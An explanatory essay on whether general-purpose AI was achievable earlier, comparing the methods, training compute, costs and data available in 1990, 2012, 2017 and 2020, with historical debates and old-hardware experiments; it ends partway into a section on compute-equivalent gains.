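# How close researchers were to general-purpose AI at earlier dates, judged in hindsight

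## What does it mean to say that general-purpose AI was already achievable?

General-purpose AI, or AGI (artificial general intelligence), is an AI system that matches people across most intellectual tasks. People disagree about the exact threshold and about whether anyone has reached it. As AI systems have improved, it has become common to say that researchers could have built AGI years earlier, that they already knew its design, or that it followed from published work without new research. These are hindsight assessments, later judgements of how far past knowledge was from a result that people have since reached or nearly reached.

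Four dates make good test cases. In 1990 researchers could train small neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting internal numbers. In 2012 a neural network running on two graphics chips won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind nearly all later language models. In 2020 OpenAI presented GPT-3, a large transformer that could attempt many tasks after seeing a few examples of each.

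Now take the claim in its plainest form: "AGI was already achievable in 2017." One person agrees, because the transformer was out and everything since looks like the same thing made bigger. Another disagrees, because no laboratory in 2017 would have spent a billion dollars on a program that predicts text. Both could be right, since they are talking about different things. The claim is incomplete until somebody fixes five parts of it:

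1. The date. The transformer paper appeared in June 2017, so January and December of that year are very different starting points.
2. The target capability. Holding a conversation, doing most office work and making discoveries in physics are all candidates.
3. The knowledge allowed. This could be everything in print by the date, or also what Google's staff knew privately. People often let in what everyone has learned since, without noticing.
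4. The budget, in money, machines and years.
5. Who would have had to do the work: an ideal team that reads everything and never backs the wrong project, or a laboratory that existed.

A complete version of the claim might be that a team as skilled as Google's could have built a system that does most office work as well as a person, given a billion dollars, five years and only the methods published by the end of 2017. This may well be false, but it is specific enough for evidence to count for or against it.

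### What goes into a model

Understanding the parts about knowledge and budget requires some idea of how people make these systems. A language model starts as a fixed structure filled with random numbers, called parameters. A computer gives it a stretch of text, has it predict what comes next, measures the error, and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce that error. After an enormous number of repetitions, the model has learned grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning. Developers then train it further, in a stage called post-training, on examples of good answers, on human ratings, or on problems whose solutions a program can check.

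The process has four inputs. Methods are the algorithms, designs and training procedures. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. Data is the text, images or problems the model learns from. Engineering is the work of making all this run on real machines. "Remaining research" means only the new knowledge people still needed at a given date, so it does not include a shortage of chips or text, however long that would have delayed a team.

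The line between new knowledge and engineering is blurry, though. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company said it had used more than 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing) at one site in Texas (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called handling that much computing power a real feat of engineering in an interview (summarised in 卜, *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型”*). The first people to do something like this presumably learn a fair amount that nobody had written down.

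According to Fried, OpenAI also said that other models played a significant role in supervising Astra's training. This is evidence against the view that money alone could have produced Astra in 2017, because nobody could have bought those models then and a team would have had to build them first.

Saying "they only had to scale it up" also leaves out the methods involved. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements increasingly come from post-training and from letting models use more computing power while they work out an answer, though more computing power in the initial training still helped. As for the budget, Fortune (2025) wrote in a profile of Brockman that the current route to AGI would need the largest infrastructure build in history.

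### Four senses of "achievable"

Even with all five parts in place, "achievable" can mean at least four things.

In the least demanding sense, general-purpose AI was achievable if a computer of the time could have run the finished program, had somebody supplied it. Running a model takes far less computation than training it, so this can be true long before anyone could have produced the program. Take a language model with 100 million parameters, which is a little smaller than OpenAI's first GPT model of 2018 and far from AGI. It performs roughly 200 million operations for each token (a word or piece of a word) that it writes. A 1990 supercomputer that sustained a billion operations a second, and had enough memory to hold the model, would have produced about five tokens a second, which is a tolerable reading speed. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, so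 training this model on two billion tokens would take 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations. The same supercomputer would have needed 38 years to do that, even if somebody had known exactly how to train the model.

A second sense is that methods published by the stated date would have sufficed with more training compute and data. Brockman made a claim of this type about the methods of 2026. In an interview for Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, he said of the debate over how far text models can go that "it is going to go to AGI." The same claim is harder to support for 2017. The transformer that Google's researchers published that year was mainly a translation system, trained on pairs of sentences in two languages. Scaling it up without other changes would, as far as anyone can tell, have produced a better translator.

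Another sense of "achievable" is that the ideas were all in print and somebody only had to combine them. The first GPT model fits this sense much better. Researchers had shown by 2015 that a network could first learn to predict ordinary text and then adapt to a particular task, though they used an older kind of network. The transformer followed in June 2017, and OpenAI combined the two in 2018. So at the end of 2017 the parts of that model were available, but nobody had yet published a complete recipe that a team could simply have scaled up. It is harder to say how obvious the combination was. Picking the right two papers out of many thousands is easy for anyone who knows the answer, and hindsight bias (the tendency to judge a solution more obvious after learning it) makes it look even easier.

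In the last sense, the one historians would care about, general-purpose AI was achievable if a real team would have tried to build it and succeeded. Google had the transformer, the machines, the data and the money, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has said that Google should have won. *奥尔特曼最新访谈* (茄子, 2026), a summary of a July 2026 interview with Altman, reports him saying that OpenAI's progress from 2016 to 2018 owed a great deal to luck, and that by rights the company should not have survived 2019 and 2020. It is easy for a winner to be modest, so this is weak evidence about luck. It is better evidence that having the necessary resources did not determine who would use them.

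Real teams also need other people's cooperation. Altman recalled that when OpenAI first approached cloud companies, chip makers and energy suppliers with its computing plans, nearly all replied that the plans were completely crazy and that no industry worked that way. 龙's *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年* reports that Microsoft was the first to say yes. A budget that looks merely large on paper may have been impossible to get at the time.

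A real team could have succeeded by discovering what was missing, even if the published ideas were not enough, so the four senses are not ordered by difficulty. Something like this happened after 2020, if Astra counts as AGI. OpenAI took six years to build it, and in that time worked out, among much else, how to train language models to reason at length before they answer. "A team starting in 2020 could have built AGI" is then true but not very interesting, unless the speaker adds a deadline or rules out new research.

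### The disputed end point

People judging how close researchers were to general-purpose AI don't know what would count as reaching it. The New Stack, quoted in Siegler's (2026) *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, reported that at the launch of Astra on September 3, 2026, Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and suggested that future observers might look back at Astra as the model that marked its arrival. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) notes that he told reporters that week "I think we're there" but left readers to decide for themselves. In an interview the same week, summarised by 卜, he said that the point at which most people would accept the label might be the previous model, Astra or the next one.

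The question is difficult partly because accounts of OpenAI's own definition of AGI differ. On launch day, Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, quoted the company's charter, which defines AGI as outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work." Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, wrote that OpenAI had once defined it as doing all such work at least as well as people. Constantin gave the definition as systems that are generally smarter than humans. The difference between "most" and "all" is large, because the last tenth of human work could easily take more research than the first nine tenths.

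Test results do not settle the question either. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark tests models on situations they have not met before. Astra scored 66% with the benchmark's standard harness (the software around a model that lets it act) and 99.9% with a more elaborate one, Forlini reported. OpenAI's previous best model had scored 7.8%. The difference between Astra's two scores came from engineering around the model, so anyone judging in hindsight whether general-purpose AI was achievable in 2017 or 2020 would have to decide whether such software counts as part of it.

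In January 2025, Altman called AGI "a very sloppy term" and said that some people would apply it to each of the five levels OpenAI uses to track progress, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*. That summer he called it "not a super-useful term," as Fortune (2025) reported. He still said in July 2026 that AGI was very close, in the interview that 龙 covered.

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, thinks general-purpose AI has yet to arrive. Kanchwala reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that in October 2026 he put it two to three years away. He means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and would test for it by asking whether a model that knew only the physics of 1911 could arrive at general relativity. His co-founder Shane Legg uses a much lower bar. On Google DeepMind's podcast, Legg described "minimal AGI" as an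 agent that can do the kinds of cognitive things that people can typically do. Very few people could derive general relativity, so a system could meet Legg's definition and still fail Hassabis's test.

### Kitty Hawk

Brockman's suggestion that people may look back on Astra has a precedent in the history of flight. On December 17, 1903, near Kitty Hawk in North Carolina, the Wright brothers made four flights, the longest of which covered 852 feet. A gust of wind then wrecked the machine, and it never flew again. The machine was useless as transport. People date the aeroplane to that day because the same line of work led within a few years to aircraft that armies and businesses wanted. If it had led nowhere, people would credit someone else with the first aeroplane.

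Astra's place may depend on later events in the same way. If its successors develop by recognisable steps into something even Hassabis would accept as general-purpose AI, then 2026, or some earlier year, will look like the natural date for its arrival. If a quite different approach gets there first, Astra may look more like an airship. In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) reads Brockman's remark as this kind of historical claim, and his own verdict is "Proto-AGI." Siegler doubts there will ever be a single moment to look back on, and objects to OpenAI's executives framing the day in hindsight before it was over.

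The comparison with flight is limited because bystanders can see whether a machine has left the ground with a person aboard, whereas people disagree about the test for AGI. Even in aviation, people argued for years over whether one early machine had been "capable" of flight. Samuel Langley, who led the Smithsonian Institution, had built a flying machine that fell into the Potomac River nine days before the Wrights flew. In 1914 the aviator Glenn Curtiss rebuilt it and got it briefly into the air, and the Smithsonian later exhibited it as the first aeroplane capable of carrying a person in flight. But Curtiss had eleven more years of aviation to draw on, and he had altered the wings and their bracing, among other things. The Smithsonian withdrew the claim in 1942.

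### How the end point changes what remained

According to The Decoder, Altman once said that "a lot of people" would have considered systems like GPT-4 to be AGI ten years earlier, but that people now shrug at them. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, is therefore one possible end point. Astra is another, and Hassabis's forecast gives a third.

| End point | Year | Years after 2017 | Years after 2020 |
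|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 6 | 3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | 9 | 6 |
| Hassabis's AGI (forecast) | 2028–2029 | 11–12 | 8–9 |

If we count calendar years from the transformer, a crude stand-in for research, the field in 2020 was halfway to GPT-4, a third of the way to Astra and about a quarter of the way to what Hassabis has in mind. These figures differ only because they use different endpoints.

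The choice of end point also changes what research remained. The best-known additions between GPT-3 and GPT-4 were much more training compute and post-training on human ratings, and researchers had already published the basic technique for the latter. Somebody who takes GPT-4 as the end point can therefore argue that most of the methods existed in 2020. From 2017, the remaining research also includes the step from a translator to a general text predictor. If Astra is the end point, the remaining research from either date also includes whatever it took to get models to reason at length and carry out long tasks on a computer. Franzen reported that OpenAI credits large-scale training together with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards.

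By Hassabis's standard, nobody can write a complete list of the advances needed for AGI. In an earlier interview with Big Technology, the host asked him about the "few advances" he had mentioned that might bring the industry closer to AGI. If some of those are still to come, they were also missing in 2017 and 2020, and any count made today is too low by an unknown amount. The psychologist Alison Gopnik would reject the exercise. "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural," she told Scientific American for *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, because different problems require different abilities, some of which conflict. If she is right, the question of how far researchers were from AGI in 2017 has no answer, though one can still ask how far they were from a particular system such as GPT-4.

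## Were the ideas, the computers or the data missing?

Building something like GPT-4 in an earlier year would have required methods, computers and training data at the same time, though people who say that researchers "already had everything" usually have only one of these in mind. In 1990 all three fell far short. In 2012 there was plenty of text, and a rich government could perhaps have paid for the computing, but nobody had the design. By the end of 2017 researchers had published most of the design.

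### The parts and their dates

Current language models combine at least eight ideas, including next-word prediction and backpropagation. Backpropagation works out how to adjust every parameter in a network with many layers, using the chain rule from calculus to carry the error at the output back one layer at a time.

Recurrent networks read a text word by word and carry forward a running summary. In ordinary recurrent networks, the summary soon loses information from more than a few words back. LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent design that learns what to keep. Attention lets a network use any earlier word directly and give it more or less weight. The transformer relies on attention without the running summary, so a computer can process all the words of a training passage at once.

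Scaling laws are formulas that predict how far a model's error will fall as its size, data and training compute grow. Training on human feedback uses people's choices between pairs of answers to make a model more likely to give the kind they prefer. In reinforcement learning on reasoning, a model writes out many attempts at a problem, and training makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely.

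"At scale" in the table means in a product with very many users or in one of the largest training runs of its time.

| Part | First statement | First working version | First use at scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction | 1948 (Claude Shannon) | 1970s (IBM speech recognition) | 2007 (Google's translation system) |
| Backpropagation | 1960s–1970s (several people) | 1986 (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams) | Mid-1990s (reading bank cheques) |
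| LSTM | 1997 | 1997 (small artificial tasks) | 2015 (Google speech recognition) |
| Attention | 2014 | 2014 (translation) | 2016 (Google Translate) |
| Transformer | June 2017 | June 2017 (translation) | 2019 (Google Search) |
| Scaling laws | December 2017 (Baidu) | January 2020 (OpenAI) | 2020 (GPT-3) |
| Human feedback | June 2017 (for deep networks) | 2017 (games, simulated robots); 2019 (text) | 2022 (ChatGPT) |
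| Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 2022 | 2022 (arithmetic, school mathematics) | 2024 (OpenAI's o1) |

Some of these dates are arguable. The 1986 paper made backpropagation popular, but others had found it earlier, as Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* points out. *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* (Lockwood, 2026) says GPT-4, in March 2023, was perhaps the first demonstration that scaling laws hold up. The table lists GPT-3 instead because OpenAI had already found in 2020 that the trend continued over two more orders of magnitude of training compute.

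By the end of 1990, the published literature included next-word prediction, backpropagation and a small recurrent network that the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman had just described. Elman's network learned to predict the next word in simple artificial sentences, with a vocabulary of about thirty words. Companies were also building hardware for neural networks. On the blog of SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, Reetuparna Das lists more than a dozen neural-network chips and machines from the late 1980s and 1990s, made by Intel, IBM, Siemens, Philips and others for uses that included translation, speech recognition and driving cars. But the networks stayed small. Bernard Widrow and Michael Lehr blamed the speed of ordinary computers in their 1990 review of thirty years of the field, which MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?*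 quotes.

The table adds only LSTM by 2012, but over the previous two decades researchers had also learned how to choose sensible random starting values for deep networks, stop them from memorising their training examples, and run them on graphics chips. Still, anyone who wanted to build a large language model in 2012 would have had to use a recurrent network, which processes words in order and so leaves most of a parallel computer idle.

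The work in the first four rows had been published by January 2017, and the work in three more by December. The papers on the transformer and on human feedback came out in the same week of June. Combining them would have taken remarkable foresight, because the first was about translating sentences and the second described, among other things, teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip.

At the end of 2020 only the item in the last row was missing, and even that is debatable, because reinforcement learning was decades old and Google DeepMind had used it to beat the world's best Go players. It could do little for reasoning in language models until those models were good enough to get some answers right, because a model that always fails gives the training nothing to reward. So the last item depended on first scaling up the others.

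The table also leaves out many small parts. The blogger dynomight, who asked why nobody built GPT-2 in 2005, lists several things besides the transformer that researchers lacked at the time, including the Adam algorithm, which sets the size of each parameter's adjustments; layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a workable range; and modern ways of cutting text into tokens. A team trying to train a large transformer without these seemingly minor inventions would have struggled badly.

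### What the computing would have cost

Zach Brown and Alex Fogelson of MIT FutureTech set aside whether the ideas existed and asked what 10²⁶ operations, roughly the training compute of a current frontier model, would have cost on the best machines of 1946 and 2012. ENIAC, which the US Army acquired in 1946, was the first programmable, electronic, general-purpose computer. Titan, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, was the world's fastest supercomputer in late 2012. The H100 is a recent Nvidia chip for AI.

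| | ENIAC (1946) | Titan (2012) | H100 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed assumed (FLOP per second) | 500 | 6.75 × 10¹⁵ | 3.96 × 10¹⁴ per chip |
| Price of the machine | $487,000 | $97 million | $1.50 an hour to rent |
| Years of use | 9 | 7 | not needed |
| Cost of 10²⁶ FLOP, in 2026 dollars | 9 billion trillion | 12 billion | 105 million |

The figure for ENIAC is about 70 million times the world's yearly output. It would have taken about 700 trillion ENIACs running for nine years.

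The Titan figure is more interesting, because it is an amount that somebody could have spent. It works like this:

1. At peak Titan did 2.7 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. MIT FutureTech assumes that training would have used 25% of that, or 6.75 × 10¹⁵.
2. Seven years is about 2.2 × 10⁸ seconds, so one Titan would have done 1.49 × 10²⁴ operations in its life. A total of 10²⁶ takes 67 Titans.
3. Each would have drawn 8,200 kilowatts for about 61,300 hours. At six cents a kilowatt-hour, that is $30 million of electricity. Adding the $97 million for the machine gives $127 million.
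4. Sixty-seven times $127 million is $8.5 billion.
5. MIT FutureTech gives no inflation factor for Titan. A factor of about 1.4, close to the rise in US consumer prices since 2012, brings the total to $12 billion.

The least reliable input is the 25%, which Brown and Fogelson adopted based on assessments by two AI models, Claude Opus and GPT-5.5, that it was historically reasonable. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL Supercomputer Named World's Most Powerful* (2012), Titan reached 17.59 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 65% of its peak, on Linpack, a standard test in which a computer solves a large set of equations. Linpack suits supercomputers unusually well, but if training had also reached 65%, the cost would fall below $5 billion.

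Time is a bigger problem. Sixty-seven Titans would have finished the job in 2019. Finishing in three months, as a modern laboratory might want, would have taken about 1,900 of them, which would have cost roughly $180 billion to buy. MIT FutureTech says that a nation-state or a very large company could in theory have afforded to train the model in 2012. That is true if the cost was $12 billion, but this figure assumes that someone else would pay for the machines during the other six and three-quarter years.

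Smaller models look much more feasible. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations, which the one real Titan could have done in about eighteen months at the same 25% utilization. For GPT-2, dynomight went back further, to BlueGene/L, a $290 million machine that the US government used for nuclear weapons research. GPT-2 probably took 10²¹ operations, which BlueGene/L could have done in 41 days at its full late-2005 speed of 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, or in about five and a half months at 25% utilization. But nobody in 2005 knew that such a model was worth building, and dynomight thinks this mattered more than the missing algorithms.

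The 1990 supercomputer in the earlier example sustained a billion operations a second. If each machine cost $20 million and lasted seven years, 10²⁶ operations would have taken 450 million machines and cost about nine quadrillion dollars. That is around 400 times the world's output in 1990, so no government could have paid for it, however determined it was.

### A slip in the MIT figures

An MIT FutureTech post says the cost fell 719 trillion-fold from ENIAC to Titan, but its own unrounded figures give 719 billion-fold, a thousand times less. The rounded costs, nine billion trillion dollars for ENIAC and 12 billion dollars for Titan, give a similar ratio of about 750 billion.

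The slip affects the argument. Brown and Fogelson assume that investment in computing for AI grew 1.5-fold a year from 1946 to 2012, or about 400 billion-fold in total, and they conclude that hardware efficiency grew almost 2,000 times more than investment did. With the corrected figure, hardware efficiency grew less than twice as much as investment. Their claim that hardware efficiency was what held AI back for most of its history may still be true, but this comparison now gives it little support.

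Their growth rate after 2012 also looks wrong. They use 4.3-fold a year, which compounds to more than 700 million-fold by 2026. AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 image contest, was trained on two graphics cards worth perhaps $600 in total. If spending had grown at that rate since then, a single training run would now cost over $400 billion. The rate makes more sense as growth in training compute, which already includes the gains from better chips.

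None of this rescues ENIAC, of course.

### Sixteen million gaming cards

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated how large a training run was possible in 2012. It simulated runs of three months on the GTX 580, the gaming card that the AlexNet team used, and looked for the largest one that wouldn't lose too much time to communication between cards. That run used 16 million cards and performed 10²⁶ operations. At about $300 each, the cards alone would have cost around $5 billion.

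The simulation divides the work among 16.8 million cards. It runs 1,024 copies of the model, each reading different text at the same time. Each copy spreads its layers over 32 groups of 512 cards, and the cards in a group split the arithmetic of its layers. Some of the inputs, such as the network delays, are Epoch AI's guesses. The plan also assumes that the engineers know how to train a transformer across millions of chips, which nobody knew in 2012.

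Power and supply would also have been problems. Each card drew up to 244 watts, so 16 million of them would have needed about four gigawatts, the output of four large nuclear reactors, excluding cooling. Nvidia sold tens of millions of gaming cards a year across all models, so an order for 16 million of one expensive model would have been hard to fill at the normal price.

The Decoder's *GPT-4 could have been trained on 2012 GPUs* reports that the 2012 run would have cost about ten times as much as one on modern hardware. Epoch AI's own numbers give a ratio of 12.5, which is $5 billion divided by the estimated $400 million cost of the 20,000 A100 chips behind GPT-4. The MIT costs give a ratio of 114, about nine times as high.

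The two estimates differ mostly because MIT FutureTech priced the Titan supercomputer and Epoch AI priced the GTX 580. Titan cost about $3.60 for each billion operations a second of peak speed, and a GTX 580 cost 19 cents. Much of that gap comes from numerical precision. Supercomputer ratings use 64-bit arithmetic, which physical simulations often need, but neural networks train well on 32 bits or fewer. A GTX 580 runs 64-bit arithmetic at an eighth of its usual speed, which raises its price for the same unit to $1.52. MIT FutureTech's figure for 2012 therefore includes the price of precision that training does not need, while its figure for the H100 uses 16-bit arithmetic. Titan's price also covers its ordinary processors, memory and network, which Epoch AI's $5 billion leaves out.

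The modern side of the comparison differs too. MIT FutureTech rents H100s by the hour at 2026 prices, whereas Epoch AI buys older A100s outright at a data-centre price of $20,000 each. The two runs behind the 12.5 ratio also differ in size. Twenty thousand A100s running for three months at 40% of their peak would do about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the simulated 2012 run. Matching that run would take 100,000 A100s, costing $2 billion, and would lower the ratio to 2.5.

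So working in 2012 would have multiplied the cost by between a few times and a hundred times, depending on what is compared. Either way, the total would have been billions of dollars, which a government could easily afford but a university would struggle to raise.

### How much text and how many pictures there were

Affordable computing is of little use without enough data to train on. DeepMind researchers found in 2022 that a language model makes the best use of its training compute with about twenty tokens of text per parameter. At six operations per parameter per token, 10²⁶ operations would suit a model with about 900 billion parameters and 18 trillion tokens of text, 60 times the 300 billion tokens used to train GPT-3.

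In 1990 researchers had nowhere near enough text to train a modern large language model. MIT FutureTech gives the example of Candide, an IBM translation system that learned from Hansard, the record of the Canadian parliament in English and French. The largest collections researchers used then held on the order of 100 million words, less than one hundred-thousandth of what such a model needs. The World Wide Web didn't open to the public until 1991.

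Much more text existed on paper. *Introducing talkie* (Willison, 2026) describes a language model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text, all written by the end of 1930. All of that text existed in 1990, but mostly in libraries. Scanning it needs good character recognition, which is itself a form of AI, as Brown and Fogelson note. Typing it instead, at sixty words a minute and ten dollars an hour, would have kept about 28,000 typists busy for a year and cost around $550 million. That would have been expensive but possible, and it would have produced nearly enough text to train GPT-3, though only in the styles of 1930 and earlier.

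By 2012 a lack of text was no longer the obstacle. Google had trained a translation system on two trillion words of web pages in 2007, and by 2012 it had scanned about 20 million books. Common Crawl, a non-profit, was giving away a copy of several billion web pages. It is less clear whether enough text was available in 2005. A reader of the blog Dynomight doubted that anyone could have assembled GPT-2's training text then, which was 40 gigabytes from more than eight million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Nobody could have selected pages that way, since Reddit opened only that year, but a search engine company could have used some other measure of quality.

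Between 2017 and 2020, the supply of ordinary text made little difference to how close researchers were to general-purpose AI. Most of GPT-3's training text came from web pages that Common Crawl had collected from 2016 to 2019. Researchers lacked two kinds of data for post-training: people's ratings of answers and large sets of checkable problems. Teams had to make these themselves and had little reason to do so before they had a model worth rating.

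Images were harder, because image recognition at the time needed labeled pictures. A guess at the next word in a text can be checked against the text itself, but a person has to say what a photograph shows. As a doctoral student, Fei-Fei Li had assembled 9,000 pictures in 101 categories, checking them herself over a few months. At Princeton in 2007 she began ImageNet, which was meant to cover every kind of object that people commonly encounter. Understanding AI reports that she and her student Jia Deng calculated that undergraduates would need more than 18 years to label the pictures. Then she heard about Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for hiring people to do small tasks, and with its workers the job took two years. The finished set had 14 million pictures in nearly 22,000 categories, and three people checked each picture.

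Li also ran a yearly contest on a smaller version of ImageNet with 1.4 million pictures. The winners in 2010 and 2011 used an older method, support vector machines, and barely improved on earlier work. AlexNet won in 2012 with 85% accuracy, ten percentage points better than the previous winner. An answer counted as right if the correct label was among the program's five best guesses.

AlexNet is the best example of an old design that needed more data and faster computers. It was a convolutional network, a type Yann LeCun had developed about twenty years earlier to read handwritten digits. His technology at one point read more than a tenth of all cheques deposited in the United States. The network he published in 1998 had seven layers and 60,000 parameters, while AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million. AlexNet added a few new tricks, but Understanding AI found little difference in architecture.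 LeCun could not have trained AlexNet in the early 1990s because no chip was fast enough. Even with a big enough supercomputer, he would have lacked the pictures, which would have been very expensive to collect before image search and Mechanical Turk.

ImageNet also gave researchers a fair way to compare methods. Without a large shared test, neural network researchers could have kept saying that their approach would win with more data, and other researchers could have kept ignoring them. Language models were not necessarily in the same position, because the transformer did not exist in 2012, while the design of AlexNet was already old.

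### McCarthy's view: only the program was missing

John McCarthy, who named artificial intelligence in the 1950s, would have thought most of these cost calculations irrelevant. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), he wrote that, in his opinion, the computers of thirty years earlier "were fast enough if only we knew how to program them."

McCarthy had held this view since at least 1976, when his student Hans Moravec argued that AI was short of raw computing power. McCarthy replied, in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), that the ideas of the day might not produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times as much processing power, and that existing computers could reach it if somebody programmed them well enough. But he accepted that the shortest path might include the million-fold increase Moravec wanted.

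In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalled McCarthy's position as the orthodoxy of the early 1970s. McCarthy used to joke that the field needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. Moravec was trying to get a computer to see in stereo, and found the department's machine hopelessly slow even for that. By his account, the computers available to AI researchers stayed at about a million instructions a second from the 1950s until around 1990. In a 1998 exchange, he said the main reason they got no faster was lack of money, and McCarthy's attitude was a minor one. He said all the money spent on AI over decades would not have bought a serious supercomputer.

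McCarthy was right that the program was missing. Nobody in 1976 could have written down anything like a transformer with a recipe for training it, and the table above supports him on this. It is less clear whether the machines of the time would have been enough. He claimed that a program for general-purpose AI exists that could have run on them, and the only way to confirm that would be to find the program.

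A million-fold increase over a million instructions a second is 10¹² a second. The AlexNet team revived interest in neural networks using two GTX 580 graphics cards, each of which did 1.6 × 10¹² operations a second. This supports Moravec's view, and also McCarthy's own concession about the shortest path.

In 2007 McCarthy called the weakness of Go programs scandalous and blamed it on poor understanding of how people divide the board into smaller problems. The programs that beat the champions nine years later learned from enormous numbers of games on a great many chips, and nobody first had to work out how people divide the board.

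McCarthy wrote that whenever a computer needs a lot of computation to do as well as people, its designers do not understand the mechanisms that would do the job efficiently. By that standard, the designers of a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train do not understand intelligence, and someone who did could use far fewer. No cost estimate can refute this, because the figures for Titan and the gaming cards apply to the method people eventually used and cannot rule out one that needs far less computation.

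But training uses computing power to find the program, a job McCarthy expected people to do themselves. Even if a program that could run on a 1976 computer exists, a 1976 computer could not have searched for it this way, and it is not clear that any number of brilliant researchers could have written it by hand.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, has made claims nearly as strong as McCarthy's. He said he would not be surprised if human ingenuity eventually got AGI onto a home computer from 1995, perhaps after hundreds of years of work, and that a superintelligence could probably fit it on a 286, a chip from 1982. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, found no written justification for either claim. He thinks the 286 has too little memory, because it can address only 16 megabytes and a person seems to need to know more than that would hold. He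 guessed there was a 75% chance that a single gaming computer of 2023 could run an AGI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann. Both men were talking about running the finished program, after years of work on making it efficient.

### Tiny models on old machines

Several people have since run modern models on old computers, and the results have led to claims that AI could have come decades earlier. In December 2024 the company EXO Labs ran a language model on a Windows 98 computer with a Pentium II processor and 128 megabytes of memory. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen later concluded that "we could have been talking to our computers for 30 years now," according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Windows 98 can run Meta's Llama AI model*.

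The speeds in EXO Labs' *Running Llama on Windows 98* do not support him. A model with 260,000 parameters wrote 39 tokens a second, but it is a toy that produces simple children's stories. One with 15 million parameters managed about one token a second. For a model with a billion parameters, about the smallest that can hold a sensible conversation, EXO Labs estimated 0.0093 tokens a second, since the model did not fit in memory. At that rate, a hundred-word answer would take four hours.

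Some results fall in between. A Reddit user ran a 50-million-parameter model on an AMD Athlon computer from around 1999 and got 1.3 tokens a second. SupraLabs, which developed the model, says the user called it "somewhat silly and inconsistent."

EXO Labs also copied finished parameters onto the old computer from a new MacBook instead of training a model there. Judging by the speed of the 15-million-parameter model, the Pentium II was doing about 30 million useful operations a second. Training that model on a billion tokens would take 9 × 10¹⁶ operations, or more than ninety years on the same machine. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the children's stories that the two smallest models were trained on, so that data would not have been available in 1998 either. The demonstration is good evidence that a 1998 computer could have run a small language model made with later technology, but it has no bearing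 on whether anyone in 1998 could have made one.

Current machines show the same difference between running a model and training one. The LessWrong post *Is it possible to prevent AGI?* argues that almost any computer of the past decade with four gigabytes of memory can now hold a conversation at the level of a ten-year-old or better. According to a correction in the post, training such a model on a good home computer would probably take a decade or so, even with a smaller model and carefully chosen text. The example still gives McCarthy's view some support, since a few years earlier no program that could do this would have fitted on such a computer.

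One experiment did include training. *ATTN/11*, by Damien Boureille, who publishes code as dbrll, is a very small transformer written for the PDP-11, a popular computer of the 1970s. It has one layer and 1,216 parameters, takes up 19 kilobytes of memory, and learns to reverse eight digits. This is harder than it sounds for a neural network, because where each digit goes depends only on its position. Training took five and a half minutes on a PDP-11/34A. Tom's Hardware reported in *Veteran Windows dev shows off AI running on 47-year-old PDP11* that Dave Plummer, a former Windows developer, repeated the training in about three and a half minutes on a faster PDP-11.

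This is better evidence than the Windows 98 demonstration because the learning itself happened on the old machine. Computers of the 1970s could have run a test of attention on a small problem, though this doesn't show that anyone at the time could have thought of it. Boureille also had the benefit of later knowledge and tools. His first version would have needed about six and a half hours. He cut that by choosing a different learning rate for each part of the network, replacing slow calculations with tables of precomputed answers, and rewriting the program in the machine's assembly language. He tested the arithmetic beforehand on a modern computer, with help from AI tools. Most importantly, he already knew that the method would work. The whole training run took roughly 20 million operations, and GPT-3 took about 10¹⁶ times as many.

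## How much of the later progress came from new methods?

The cost estimates for 2012 assume a team that already knows how to train a modern transformer. A team limited to the methods published by then would probably have used an LSTM. It would have needed more computing power to predict text as well as a transformer does, and the size of that difference measures how much the later methods contributed.

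New methods reduced the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of performance. Estimates of the reduction over roughly the decade before 2023 range from under a hundredfold to 22,000-fold, mainly because the newer methods save far more computing power in large training runs than in small ones.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers usually compare language-modeling methods by their loss, which is the average of −ln p over many tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 5.3 corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about one in 200, and a loss of 1.9 to about one in seven.

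The compute-equivalent gain of a new method, f(C), is the factor by which it reduces the compute needed to match a model trained the old way with compute C. If an LSTM trained with 10¹⁸ operations performs as well as a transformer trained with 10¹⁷, then f(10¹⁸) = 10.

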